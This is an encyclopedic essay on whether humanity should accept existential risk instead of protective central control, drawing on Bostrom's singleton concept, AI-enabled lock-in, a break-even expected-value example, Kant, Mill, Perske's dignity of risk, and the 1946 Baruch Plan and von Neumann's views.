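# Whether humanity should accept grave risk rather than protective central control

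## The claim and the terms it depends on

Protective control is one response to technology powerful enough to destroy civilisation. It sets enforced limits on what people, firms or states may develop or do, to keep humanity safe. In the strongest versions, a single authority enforces the limits worldwide. The opposing view is that humanity should stay free and accept the risk.

The rival answer is that a civilisation should learn to handle dangerous technology through its own choices, even at some risk of destroying itself. On this view, it should not hand those choices to a central authority that can overrule it for its own protection.

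This claim has no standard statement. Its parts come from philosophers of freedom since Kant, the debate over world government after 1945, and more recent work on threats to humanity's survival. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, identifies the values at stake as political liberty, technological progress, and the belief that liberty produces progress. It also describes the difficulty, which is that a small chance of catastrophe can outweigh a technology's large expected benefits. The claim doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. "Some risk" could mean one chance in a thousand or one in two, and a reader who accepts the claim at one in a thousand may well reject it at one in two.

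### Four arguments

Defenders of the claim tend to give several reasons at once. There are at least four, and evidence that refutes one can leave the others unaffected.

The worth argument is that survival without self-government is worth much less than survival with it. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, takes from Hannah Arendt, the theorist of totalitarianism, the idea that people who lose their political being lose the condition of their existence as humans. To refute the worth argument, a critic would have to show that people under permanent control could live about as well as free people. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) suggests that a future dictator with very advanced AI might design the population to endorse the regime, and would then need neither surveillance nor repression. If these people's contentment is enough to show that they live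 about as well as free people, the worth argument fails. A defender of the argument therefore has to explain what they lack, even though they would deny lacking it.

The risk argument is that central control raises the total danger. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how this could happen in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). When one state among many adopts a ruinous system, its rivals may overtake it, its neighbours may intervene, some of its people may leave, and better-run societies give reformers a model. A world under one bad authority has none of these correctives. Trying to create such an authority by force, against powerful opponents, is also dangerous. Bostrom counts the ability to stop arms races as a benefit of a single authority. The risk argument fails if the combined chance of extinction and permanent tyranny is lower with control than without it. If the argument holds,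 humanity does not have to choose between freedom and safety, because giving up freedom would not make it safer.

According to the learning argument, people develop judgement only by using it. Scientific American's *Our Ethics Must Catch Up with Our Increasingly Powerful Technology* compares humanity to a 16-year-old with a new licence and a 500-horsepower Ferrari. A new driver does need practice, but perhaps in a less powerful car. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gives the standard objection that with existential disasters "there is no opportunity to learn from errors". Human attitudes to danger developed through trial and error with epidemics, wars and accidents, which all left survivors who could learn from them. So the learning argument fails if survivable mistakes don't teach what unsurvivable ones would have taught, or if people can acquire the judgement under protection. It is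 strongest against control that is meant to be temporary, because under a permanent guardian that never failed, humanity would not need the judgement to survive, though it might still want it for other reasons.

The entitlement argument is that nobody has the right to be humanity's guardian, meaning any body, human or artificial, with the power to overrule humanity's choices in order to protect it. The argument does not depend on outcomes. *Democratising Risk* criticises the influential "techno-utopian approach" to studying these dangers as unrepresentative of most people's values and aligned with elites who contribute to the risk. A guardian drawn from such a group would protect its own idea of what matters. One answer to the argument is to describe a procedure by which humanity could really authorise a guardian. The other is to show that a danger can be grave enough to make authorisation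 unnecessary, as Bostrom does when he denies that national sovereignty is a legitimate excuse for inaction against a major existential risk. Mill's distinction between harm to oneself and harm to others also weakens the comparison with ordinary paternalism (restricting an agent's choices for its own good without its consent), because whoever builds a world-ending device endangers people who never agreed to it.

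### Permanent tyranny as an existential risk

The debate relies heavily on the term "existential risk", whose definition favours neither side as much as one might expect. Bostrom sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

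The second half of the definition includes tyranny. Bostrom lists a world government that permanently stops technological progress, and a repressive global regime that realises only a small part of what a better future could hold. *Existential risk*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum by Bloom, Pace and colleagues, gives both extinction and permanent global totalitarianism as examples. A policy of protective control may therefore reduce one existential risk while increasing another, so even someone who cares only about avoiding existential catastrophe has to ask how likely the protecting authority is to become one.

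This classification depends heavily on duration. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would be extremely horrible, Bostrom writes, and could be terminal for persecuted groups, but it counts as endurable for humanity as a whole because recovery would be possible. The term distinguishes such a decade from a permanent loss, without implying that the terror would be tolerable.

The definition also depends on a value judgement about what counts as "potential". Bostrom includes the development of a "posthuman" civilisation of technologically enhanced beings, so by his definition a benevolent world government that froze technology forever would be an existential disaster. A reader who would be happy with a stable, modest, well-governed human world need not agree. *Democratising Risk* objects that defining existential risk by lost value ties the whole field to one group's values. This objection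 is strong in the case of a benign but stagnant world, but much weaker in the case of a permanent tyranny, which people of almost any outlook would want to escape.

### Guardians, singletons and lock-in

Bostrom's term "singleton" covers far more than the world dictatorship that critics of control often picture. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. Examples would include a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background conditions and was almost undetectable in daily life, and even a shared moral code that its followers enforced on one another.

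A world republic that only carried out its citizens' decisions would be a singleton but not a guardian. An alliance that controlled one dangerous technology and nothing else could be a guardian without being a singleton, because it could overrule everyone on that subject and still have rivals. The worth argument is strongest against a singleton that decides everything and much weaker against one that bans a single class of weapon. The entitlement argument applies to both, unless the people under the ban have authorised it.

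Lock-in, a state in which the world's values or institutions can no longer change, separates an existential catastrophe from a bad century. Scholars disagree about its exact definition. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) defines it by predictability rather than impossibility. Before some moment there is notable uncertainty about how an important feature of the long-run future will turn out, and after it far fewer outcomes have any real probability. Forethought gives a reason to prefer this definition, which is that rulers who keep shaping society in their own way might be able to change their minds at any time but never do so, and a definition that required change to be impossible would miss this case.

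No regime has lasted forever, but Finnveden and colleagues go through the causes of past instability and find that each could disappear, which would make permanent tyranny possible. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, but a world government would face no foreign armies. Leaders age and die, but AI systems could keep enforcing a leader's wishes. New technologies upset old values, but this would stop if people stopped inventing them. Their claim is about what would be feasible once AI can do everything a person can, and they say little about how likely anyone is to do it.

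Some lock-in may be desirable. Finnveden and colleagues give basic human rights as an example, and suggest that an institution might resist all change except from a few endorsed sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Permanent control is therefore not the same as permanent tyranny, and an argument against one is not necessarily an argument against the other.

Temporary control may not stay temporary. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which a world government entrenches itself for 10 years, uses those years to secure another 20, uses the 20 to secure 40, and so on. Nobody needs to have planned a permanent regime. MacAskill also proposes a benign counterpart, a one-month pause in frontier AI development that decision-makers could renew for as long as they needed to think. Jacob Watts, commenting on the essay, pointed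 out that its similar proposal for a temporary world constitution, which delegates would renegotiate at intervals, might equally describe a gradual slide into lock-in. The two processes could look much alike from the inside for some time, so a formal expiry date is weak evidence that control will expire.

### Technological maturity and technological adulthood

Technological maturity means having capabilities close to the feasible maximum. It is a measure of power, so a civilisation could be technologically mature and still be cruel, foolish or enslaved. Maturity would even help a tyrant, because no further invention would unsettle the regime.

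Technological adulthood is the condition in which a civilisation can hold dangerous technology without destroying itself and without a guardian. Carl Sagan sketched something close to it in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), in a passage that *Plan B for Strong AI* (Bess, 2020) uses as an epigraph. Sagan imagines many planets whose civilisations suddenly gain immense powers through science. Some "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and pass safely through the "time of perils", while others perish. Later writers use "time of perils" for the hypothesis that existential risk is high now and will become very low if humanity survives this period.

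Sagan's survivors accept limits, so adulthood in this sense is compatible with strict laws, inspections and bans. It differs from guardianship in who sets the limits and who can revise them. The boundary is blurry in practice because a treaty that looks like self-restraint when free states adopt it and can amend it looks like guardianship to a state that joined under threat of attack.

### A break-even calculation

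An example with invented numbers shows how the two existential risks trade off. Suppose that without control humanity survives with probability 80%, and that a free future is worth 1 and extinction 0. The expected value of freedom is then 0.80. Suppose that control raises survival to 95%, but that, if humanity survives, there is a probability *t* that the control has become a permanent tyranny worth only 0.1. If it has not, the future is again worth 1. The expected value of control is

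0.95 × [(1 − *t*) × 1 + *t* × 0.1] = 0.95 × (1 − 0.9*t*).

Setting this equal to 0.80 gives *t* ≈ 17.5%. Control is the better option only if *t* is below that figure. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps survival without control at 80%.

| Assumption | Survival with control | Value of permanent tyranny | Break-even *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 95% | 0.1 | 17.5% |
| Tyranny is as bad as extinction | 95% | 0 | 15.8% |
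| Tyranny is worth half a free future | 95% | 0.5 | 31.6% |
| Control works less well | 85% | 0.1 | 6.5% |
| Freedom has its own 5% chance of ending in permanent tyranny | 95% | 0.1 | 21.8% |

The row that equates tyranny with extinction corresponds to Bostrom's Maxipok rule, which is to maximise the probability of an "okay" outcome, meaning any outcome without existential disaster. The last row is included because a world without a guardian can also end in tyranny. Bostrom mentions the possibility that a single state or group gains a decisive technological lead and uses it against everyone else.

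The answer changes much more if the tyranny is temporary. Suppose it fills a fraction *f* of the future, with freedom afterwards. The expected value of control is then 0.95 × (1 − 0.9*ft*). A century of tyranny in a future of 10,000 years makes *f* equal to 0.01, so even if tyranny is certain, control is worth about 0.94, well above the 0.80 for freedom. Freedom would have the higher expected value only if the certain tyranny lasted more than about 1,750 of the 10,000 years. This result depends on weighing every century equally. For someone who counts only the people now alive, a tyranny of 80 years is close to permanent, and the threshold probability of tyranny falls most of the way back to 17.5%.

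It also depends on a civilisation released from control being as capable as one that was never controlled, and the learning argument is that this is false. If the released civilisation then had to face the same technologies without practice, and had less than about an 84% chance of surviving them, control would be the worse choice even without tyranny (0.95 × 0.84 is roughly 0.80). On the worth argument, control is also the worse choice without tyranny if life under a benign guardian is worth less than about 0.84 of a free life. The formula leaves out the entitlement argument because its defenders deny that a good enough expected value gives anyone the right to rule. It also leaves out growth and the passage of time, which economists include in their models of acceptable risk.

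The example also simplifies the debate by offering only two options, and few people in the debate hold either. William Gillis comes close to one in his review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He calls the need for control a trap and would answer dangerous possibilities by opening up more possibilities. Bostrom, whom critics often associate with the other option, recommended measures well short of a world state in 2002. He wanted international agreements and "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For self-replicating nanotechnology, he wanted temporary limits on use, with monitoring, until defences existed. He also defended pre-emptive force against a state that refused to join, but only as a last resort and no greater than necessary.

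Intermediate policies also change the comparison. Suppose that a narrow, revisable set of controls raises the chance of survival only from 80% to 85%, with a 1% chance of turning into permanent tyranny. Its expected value is 0.85 × 0.991, or about 0.84. A world authority with a 95% chance of survival must then exceed 0.84 instead of 0.80, which requires its own chance of becoming a permanent tyranny to be below about 12.6%.

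## Freedom as the condition of maturity, from Kant to the dignity of risk (1784–1972)

A civilisation's chance of surviving dangerous technology depends partly on its judgement, and according to the learning argument, people develop judgement by exercising freedom. The classic source is the Prussian philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that people become fit for freedom only by having it. Kant wrote about churchgoers, serfs and citizens, and later writers applied similar ideas to colonies and to disabled people. In all these cases somebody survives the mistake, so the argument could be right about them and still fail for humanity as a whole, where a mistake might leave no survivors.

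### Leading-strings

In *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), Kant defined immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without guidance from someone else. He called it "self-incurred" when people have the understanding but lack the courage to use it. The guardians he described were everyday figures, such as a spiritual adviser who acts as a person's conscience or a doctor who decides their diet. He accused guardians of causing the incapacity that they then cite. They make people docile, like domestic animals, forbid them to take a single step without leading-strings (the reins that held up toddlers), and then show them how dangerous it would be to walk alone.

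If Kant was right, people's poor judgement under a guardian is weak evidence of how they would judge after some years of freedom. This matters less when deciding whether to set up a world guardian, because humanity's record with dangerous technology so far comes from states that had no guardian. It would matter a great deal later, when a guardian had to decide whether humanity was ready to do without it.

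In 1784 Kant wrote that the danger of walking alone was "not in fact so very great", since people would learn "after a few falls". But the freedom he asked for was narrow. It was the freedom to publish one's reasoning, which he called the most innocuous of all. An officer must obey an order on duty but may criticise it afterwards in print, and a citizen must pay a tax but may write that it is unjust. Kant admired Frederick the Great of Prussia for letting his subjects argue as much as they liked so long as they obeyed, and added that a ruler could allow this only with a large, disciplined army. A government that inspected every laboratory, but let anyone denounce the inspections in print, would satisfy much of what Kant asked for.

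Kant went further nine years later in *Religion within the Limits of Bare Reason* (1793). In a footnote, he complained about clever people who say that a nation struggling for civil freedom, a landowner's serfs, or mankind in matters of belief is not yet ripe for freedom. He argued that people's reason ripens only through their own efforts, which they can make only when they are free. If they had to ripen first, they would never become free.

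In the same note, Kant conceded that the first attempts at freedom will be crude and will usually bring "a more painful and more dangerous state" than life under orders and care. He also had no complaint against rulers who, under pressure of circumstances, postpone freedom "far, very far, into the future". But he condemned the principle that people under such control are essentially unfit for freedom, and that a ruler may therefore keep them unfree indefinitely. He wrote that rulers find this principle convenient, and asked whether it was also just.

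The argument refutes the demand for full readiness before any freedom. It is much weaker against a plan to widen freedom gradually, because people can practice with partial freedom. The English historian Thomas Babington Macaulay made the point more famous and dropped the concessions. In *Milton* (1825), he compared politicians who would withhold liberty until people are fit for it to "the fool in the old story" who would not enter the water until he could swim. He expected the disorder of new freedom to pass within a few years, as people learned to reason and "hostile theories" corrected each other. But people usually learn to swim in shallow water, so the comparison does not show that they should receive full freedom at once.

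### The paternal state and the world state

In the same year as his note on ripeness, Kant made a second objection to guardians, an early form of the entitlement argument, which doesn't depend on what people learn. In *Theory and Practice* (1793), he imagined a government that treats its subjects as a father treats young children who cannot tell what is good for them. The subjects wait for the ruler to decide how they ought to be happy, and rely on his kindness in wanting their happiness at all. Kant called this "the greatest conceivable despotism". Even if the ruler is entirely benevolent and wise, he wrongs his subjects because they have no rights, and a good outcome does not restore those rights.

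Kant still allowed the state considerable power. He defined right as the restriction of each person's freedom so that it can coexist with everyone else's. He also accepted laws that promote prosperity, such as limits on imports, when the head of state judges that the country needs them to withstand its enemies. Such laws are meant to secure the commonwealth's "continued existence", not to make people happy against their will. A guardian could defend a ban on engineered plagues in almost the same words.

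The Kant Lexicon's *Despotism* separates Kant's attack on paternalism from his use of "despotism" for a government in which one person both makes the laws and carries them out. A world authority could avoid paternalism by confining itself to preventing extinction and still be despotic in the second sense. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2004) calls the political theory Kant built on his principle of freedom "complex and controversial", and one reason is that he denied people any right to resist a ruler by force, even a tyrant. He left them "freedom of the pen", which offers little protection against permanent tyranny.

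In *On Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant preferred a world of separate states, with its standing danger of war, to a universal monarchy formed by one power absorbing the rest. He thought that laws lose their force as a government extends its reach, and that a soulless despotism would destroy the seeds of good and then collapse into anarchy. The modern fear is that a world monarchy would last, because the technologies that Finnveden and colleagues describe could enforce a ruler's wishes at any distance and for any length of time. If they are right, Kant's reason for expecting anarchy no longer holds, and his concern about despotism becomes more serious.

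Kant also opposed international anarchy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy*, his theory includes both an innate right to freedom and a duty to enter a civil condition, meaning life under shared laws. He proposed a federation of states as a substitute for a world republic, which he thought states would refuse to join. He wrote that a war of extermination could bring perpetual peace only in the graveyard of the human race, and he wanted an absolute prohibition on such a war and on the means that lead to it. Defenders of accepting grave risk can cite Kant on guardians, but this passage counts against their position.

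### Mill's principle and its exception

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, a rule philosophers now call the harm principle. The person's own good, physical or moral, is a reason to argue or plead with them but never to compel them. Mill thought that people develop by choosing, and he compared mental and moral powers to muscles, which strengthen only with use. He also wanted different "experiments of living", because nobody knows beforehand which ways of life will suit people, and when an experiment fails, both those who tried it and those who watched can learn from it.

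Mill's discussion of poisons is close to the modern problem of technology that can be used for good or harm. If people bought poison only to commit murder, the state could ban it. Because they also buy it for innocent purposes, Mill preferred warning labels and a register of who bought what, and why. These rules leave honest buyers free to buy it, but the register is useful only if people survive to investigate the crime. Mill did not discuss a poison that could kill everyone, and his reasons for preferring registration to prohibition are much weaker in that case.

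Mill excluded children from the harm principle, and also "backward" societies in which "the race itself may be considered as in its nonage", nonage being the legal condition of a minor. He wrote that despotism is a legitimate way to govern such people if the ruler aims to improve them and succeeds. The exception ends when a people can improve through free and equal discussion.

Mill spent 35 years working for the East India Company, which ruled much of India until 1858, and he wrote its defence to Parliament when it was about to lose that power. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he held that settler colonies such as Canada and Australia were fit to govern themselves but India was not. Macaulay had taken the same view in 1833, eight years after he mocked the fool who would not enter the water until he could swim. He told the House of Commons that Britain could not give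 India representative institutions. He hoped that British rule would one day educate Indians into a capacity for better government, but said he did not know whether that day would ever come.

Mill's exception has conditions, but he gave no test of maturity that a subject people could pass and no date by which the ruler had to hold one. The ruler also judged whether the people were ready, and would lose an empire if they were. A defender can fairly say that Mill thought immaturity was a stage of history, not a biological fact. In 1919 the Covenant of the League of Nations wrote an exception like Mill's into international law, placing peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" under the tutelage of "advanced nations". Of the territories under this system, only Iraq gained formal independence before the Second World War, and Britain kept air bases there. In 1960 the United Nations General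 Assembly rejected the whole approach, declaring that inadequate preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence".

Historians of political thought disagree about how deeply the exclusion is rooted in liberalism. In *Liberalism and Empire* (1999), Uday Singh Mehta traces it to liberal habits of thought. Liberals credited all human beings with the same capacities, so when they met an unfamiliar society they read its differences as childhood, an early stage of a development whose end they thought they already knew. In *A Turn to Empire* (2005), Jennifer Pitts thinks the exclusion reflected a change within liberalism that was not inevitable. Adam Smith and Edmund Burke sharply criticised empire in the eighteenth century, and support for it became dominant among British and French liberals only later. She criticises Mill for crudely dividing the world into civilised and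 barbarous peoples, which erased the differences among those he called barbarous.

If Pitts is right, one can keep Mill's case for liberty and delete the exception. Mehta's reading is more awkward for both sides of the argument about humanity's future. A guardian of humanity would justify its power by humanity's immaturity and also decide when that immaturity had ended, much as Britain did in India. But people who want humanity to "grow up" in freedom also put it on a scale of maturity, and once they describe it as a child or an adolescent, their opponents can reasonably ask who should act as its parents.

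### The dignity of risk

A smaller and kinder version of the argument comes from care for disabled people. Robert Perske, who ran an Omaha association for children with intellectual disabilities, studied services in Denmark and Sweden. His paper *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (1972), whose title uses the professional term of the time, reported that staff there were deliberately putting ordinary risks back into people's lives. Stockholm youth clubs required members to find their own way to the city centre. Leaders would take a group to an unfamiliar district and expect everyone to get home alone, or plan a day out and then arrange to be "called away". In Örebro, Perske watched a 19-year-old with Down's syndrome work a punch press that could have crushed his hand.

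Perske argued that overprotection stunts development, and that it damages people's sense of their own dignity and lowers them in the eyes of others, which he called a "dehumanizing indignity in safety". The first reason is Kant's learning argument, and the second is close to the worth argument. Perske went further than many of his peers, who wanted integration in housing and employment but had not extended it to risk. The Institute on Community Integration's *40 Big Ideas* links the dignity of risk to the later self-determination movement, which gave disabled people more control over their own support.

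His evidence is first-hand observation. He gives no accident figures and no comparison with sheltered workshops, and says only that the workers "for the most part" met their foremen's expectation that they would be safe. He asked only for a "fair and prudent share" of normal risk, "commensurate with their functioning". Supervision in the trial apartments ranged from intensive to none, and pupils at one boarding school spent a weekend on their own and then came back to discuss it. In a workshop for deaf men, the foreman knew they could not hear a lathe about to break, so he taught them to watch for it.

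Humanity lacks most of what made this work. Perske could call a risk normal because other factory workers faced it too, but humanity has no other civilisations with which to compare its risk of extinction. The Swedish trainees also had a trainer. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on existential risk, points out that humanity has no comparable guardian.

### From one person to a civilisation

The most serious difficulty is that someone must survive a mistake to learn from it. Kant's toddler gets up again after falling, and other people can learn from Mill's failed experiments, but nobody could learn from an experiment that killed everyone. Bostrom makes this objection to trial and error, and nothing in Kant, Macaulay or Perske answers it directly.

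The best reply is that a civilisation can learn from smaller failures of the same kind. A laboratory leak that kills ten people, or a false alarm that almost starts a war, may teach what the full disaster could not, as the deaf workers learned the signs of a breaking lathe before one broke. How much this learning helps depends on how dangerous the first risk is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a civilisation will face ten dangerous technologies, each with a 10% chance of ending it. If it learns nothing, it survives all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If each danger it survives halves the risk from the next, its chance rises to about 81%. But if the first danger carries a 50% risk, its chance is only 29%, even with the same halving. However fast it learns, its chance of surviving all ten cannot exceed its chance of surviving the first. The reply therefore works only if the small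 failures come first and resemble the large one, and it supports limiting early risks as much as it supports freedom.

Protective control is not paternalism when it stops someone from endangering others. Kant and Mill would both let a government close a laboratory that was building a pathogen that could kill billions, whatever risk the scientists had accepted for themselves. Kant was stricter still about risking other people's lives. In the pages around his note on ripeness, he rejects the view that an act is permissible because it may well be right. His example is an inquisitor who sends a heretic to his death because of a revelation that might be mistaken. Someone who risks the whole world for a probable benefit is in a similar position, and so, to a lesser degree, is a guardian that coerces the whole world because of a doubtful forecast.

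A defender of freedom can accept all this and still object to a guardian. The harm principle justifies stopping a particular harm, but Mill warned that governments abuse prevention far more easily than punishment, because almost any liberty makes some crime easier to commit. A power to forbid whatever might contribute to a catastrophe would have very few limits. The word "paternalism" fits one case, that of a guardian overruling a risk that humanity as a whole has agreed to take. No such agreement exists, and philosophers have only recently asked whether democratic consent could supply one. Until there is one, the charge of paternalism has force against a guardian that claims the right to overrule everyone, but almost none against a law that closes one laboratory.

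Future people complicate the matter because they cannot consent. Kant considered a synod of clergymen who swear to keep their doctrine unchanged for all time. He declared such a contract void, even if the supreme power ratified it, because one age may not prevent the next from correcting its errors. A permanent guardian clearly fails this test. A gamble with extinction seems to fail it too, since there might be no next age to make corrections.

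The unborn can consent to neither protection nor danger, so their lack of consent does not settle the choice. The living can still leave their successors both alive and able to change the rules. Kant's essay contains a rough standard for this. He wrote that a people might impose a restrictive order on itself "for a specified short period" while it waits for a better solution, provided that anyone may publish criticism of the order in the meantime. A temporary ban on a dangerous technology could meet that standard, but not if officials renewed it indefinitely or punished people for questioning it. This is the best reply available, but it supports revisable limits more than running a grave risk.

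Finally, humanity is not one agent. A child who falls learns from the fall, but in a civilisation one group may take the risk, a second may die of it and a third may learn from it. Kant had an answer, because he was more hopeful about publics than about individuals. He thought that a single person rarely escapes immaturity alone, but that enlightenment is "almost inevitable" for a public left free, because a few independent minds, including some of the guardians, will spread the habit of thinking for themselves. In another essay of 1784, on universal history, he held that human reason develops fully only in the species, over many generations. He added in 1793 that a ruler who silences critics denies himself knowledge he would have acted on. On this account a society can learn without being a single mind, but it needs a press, open argument and a record of what went wrong.

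That answer is good when people need to gain knowledge, but weaker when they need to learn restraint. Even if everyone knows that a weapon is ruinous, one state may build it anyway, out of ambition or fear that a rival will build it first. Kant's remedy among individuals was law backed by force, but the federation he proposed for states could not compel its members, so it could not have stopped a state determined to build the weapon.

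## World government or the risk of nuclear war (1945–1961)

By August 1945 the United States had a bomb that could destroy a city. Many of the physicists who had built it decided that only an authority above national governments, with the power to compel them that Kant's federation lacked, could prevent its use in another war. They made this case in *One World or None* (1946), a short book with chapters by Albert Einstein, Niels Bohr, Robert Oppenheimer and others. The investor Peter Thiel has since reused the title as a warning against world government.

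### The case for a world authority

The physicists started from the premise that defence against atomic bombs would fail. In an ordinary air war, a country could wear its attacker down by shooting down a tenth of the bombers in each raid. The same defence would be useless against atomic bombs, because a single aircraft that got through could destroy a city. Secrecy offered no lasting protection either. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime research, warned in 1944 that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, four years after the first American one, so they were about right. Several rivals would soon hold a weapon that favoured surprise attack, and a treaty would restrain them only if somebody could enforce it.

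The argument for world government depends on the doubtful assumption that armed rivals must sooner or later fight. The American strategist Bernard Brodie argued in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946) that fear of retaliation might stop them. If he was right, hostile states could avoid nuclear destruction without a world government, through a long armed peace.

Einstein wrote in the Atlantic Monthly in November 1945 that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union should found a world government and entrust it with the secret of the bomb. He admitted that he feared the tyranny of such a government, but he feared another war more, even though he did not expect it to end humanity. He thought that perhaps two-thirds of the world's people would die and that the rest could rebuild.

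The British philosopher Bertrand Russell had wanted a world government since the First World War. *Russell's view of life without world government* points out that this was odd for him, because he would rather risk tyranny than anarchy between states but preferred to err towards anarchy at home. He compared nuclear weapons to gunpowder. Medieval barons could defy a king from their castles until kings had artillery that could knock the castles down, which they then seldom needed to fire. Russell conceded that a world government might be oppressive at first, but argued that national governments had been oppressive too. People had taken 5,000 years to get from the pharaohs to the American Constitution, and he thought they might need another 5,000 to turn a bad world government into a good one.

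The comparison is flawed because a world government, unlike the pharaohs and the kings, would have no neighbours and would face none of the outside correctives that Bostrom lists. Russell did propose limiting the world federation to the powers it needed to prevent war, with no say over religion, economic structure or political systems. Some people feared that its army might seize power, and he replied that civil authorities had kept control of their armies even in Nazi Germany. This isn't very reassuring, because the civil authorities there were the Nazis themselves.

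For a time, Russell was also willing to create the authority by force. In 1945 he wrote that he would rather see the United States conquer the world than see several independent great powers continue. Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, concludes that Russell publicly supported a form of preventive war in those years, although he later denied it for a while. The Harvard Crimson's *Distinguished Dissenter* quotes his 1959 admission that he had favoured pressing the American plan for atomic control on the Soviet Union, if necessary by threatening war. He turned to a strengthened United Nations once the Soviet Union had its own bomb. By his own reasoning, the chance to impose a world authority lasted about four years, and taking it would have risked the kind of war the authority was supposed to prevent.

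### The Baruch Plan

The American plan was for an authority over atomic energy alone. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) designed it in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, written for a State Department committee under Dean Acheson. They concluded that inspectors could not police a simple ban. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so an inspector would have to judge the intentions of the people running it, who would usually understand the work better than the inspector did. Barnard and colleagues therefore proposed that only an international agency be allowed to own and run such plants, so that any national plant would be a violation whatever its owner intended.

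Bernard Baruch, a financier and adviser to presidents, presented a revised version to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would take control of the world's uranium and thorium. It would manage every plant that produced bomb material in dangerous quantities and own what the plants produced. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives, so that it would always know more than anyone who tried to cheat. States and their citizens could be licensed to run research reactors and produce some power. The Authority would review the line between dangerous and safe work as knowledge changed.

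The plan would scatter plants and stockpiles around the world, so that a country which seized those on its territory would not gain a monopoly. Baruch thought that such a country might still have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He therefore added punishment, which Barnard and colleagues had left out. The treaty would fix "immediate and certain" penalties for having a bomb or bomb material illegally, seizing the Authority's plants, interfering with its work, or running dangerous projects without a licence. The five permanent members of the Security Council would lose their veto in these cases, because otherwise each could use it to protect itself. Acheson thought the clause was useless, because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rule.

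The Authority would have been a guardian without being a singleton, but Baruch doubted that control could stop at atomic weapons. Before a country gave up its winning weapons, he said, it would want a guarantee against biological weapons, gas and perhaps war itself. He welcomed this, and remarked that someone who learns to say "A" can learn the rest of the alphabet. A critic of protective control could quote this remark as a warning that a narrow guardian can become a general one.

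Within days, the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead a treaty that would ban the weapons and require existing bombs to be destroyed within three months, with controls to follow. On 24 July he rejected Baruch's plan. One reason, according to Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), an account sympathetic to the Soviet side, was that the Authority would decide by majority vote and the United States could count on the majority. Each side also wanted the other to go first. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium and admit foreign inspectors while the United States still had its bombs, whereas the United States would have had to destroy its bombs under Gromyko's plan before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. Barnard and colleagues had accepted in the Acheson–Lilienthal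 report that international control would remove nearly all of America's advantages, but only over a period of years.

Better terms might not have won Soviet agreement. Stalin had a bomb programme of his own, and the Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicate that he and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement was possible or desirable. In late December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed it in the Security Council.

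Nobody ever built the Authority, so we can't know whether it would have kept to its limits. The negotiations are better evidence about consent. Most of the world's governments supported Baruch's proposal, but the Soviet government, the one it most needed to bind, did not consent. Soviet negotiators in effect raised the entitlement argument, because their government suspected that the guardian would in practice be the United States.

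### Von Neumann and day-to-day judgement

The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the atomic bomb and sat on the American Atomic Energy Commission, thought that no general remedy existed. Von Neumann (1955) argued in *Can we survive technology?* that industry had grown safely for two centuries because it had room to expand. New machines affected ever larger areas, and states and markets grew to match. By 1955 the effects had reached the size of the earth, so that room was running out. He predicted that existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been in 1900.

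Von Neumann expected the problem to outgrow nuclear weapons. His main example was climate control, since measures taken in the Arctic might change the weather in countries far to the south. Fabius Maximus' *One of humanity's greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018), an annotated copy of the essay, notes that scientists are still far from the predictive skill he expected within decades. His general argument does not depend on that forecast. He held that the most useful techniques are often the most destabilising, so the danger comes from technological power itself rather than from a few wicked inventions.

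This is why he called bans a "pseudosolution". Useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that any official separation would dissolve within about a decade. Military secrecy fails even sooner, but keeping a secret for a few years is still useful, while a ban on a ruinous technology has to last. Whoever broke the ban would gain an advantage over everyone who kept it, so enforcement would have to be worldwide. He wrote that an authority able to enforce it would have to be so far-reaching and nearly perfect that its existence would mean states had already settled their quarrels, which implies that they would hardly need it. He added that people would accept such restraint only after the disasters it was meant to prevent.

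Von Neumann would have preferred to abolish war, but he noted that the revulsion against it after 1918 had lasted less than twenty years. He thought everything except judgement would fail, so he recommended "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", which would require patience, flexibility and intelligence. He came close to describing technological adulthood, although he did not celebrate it.

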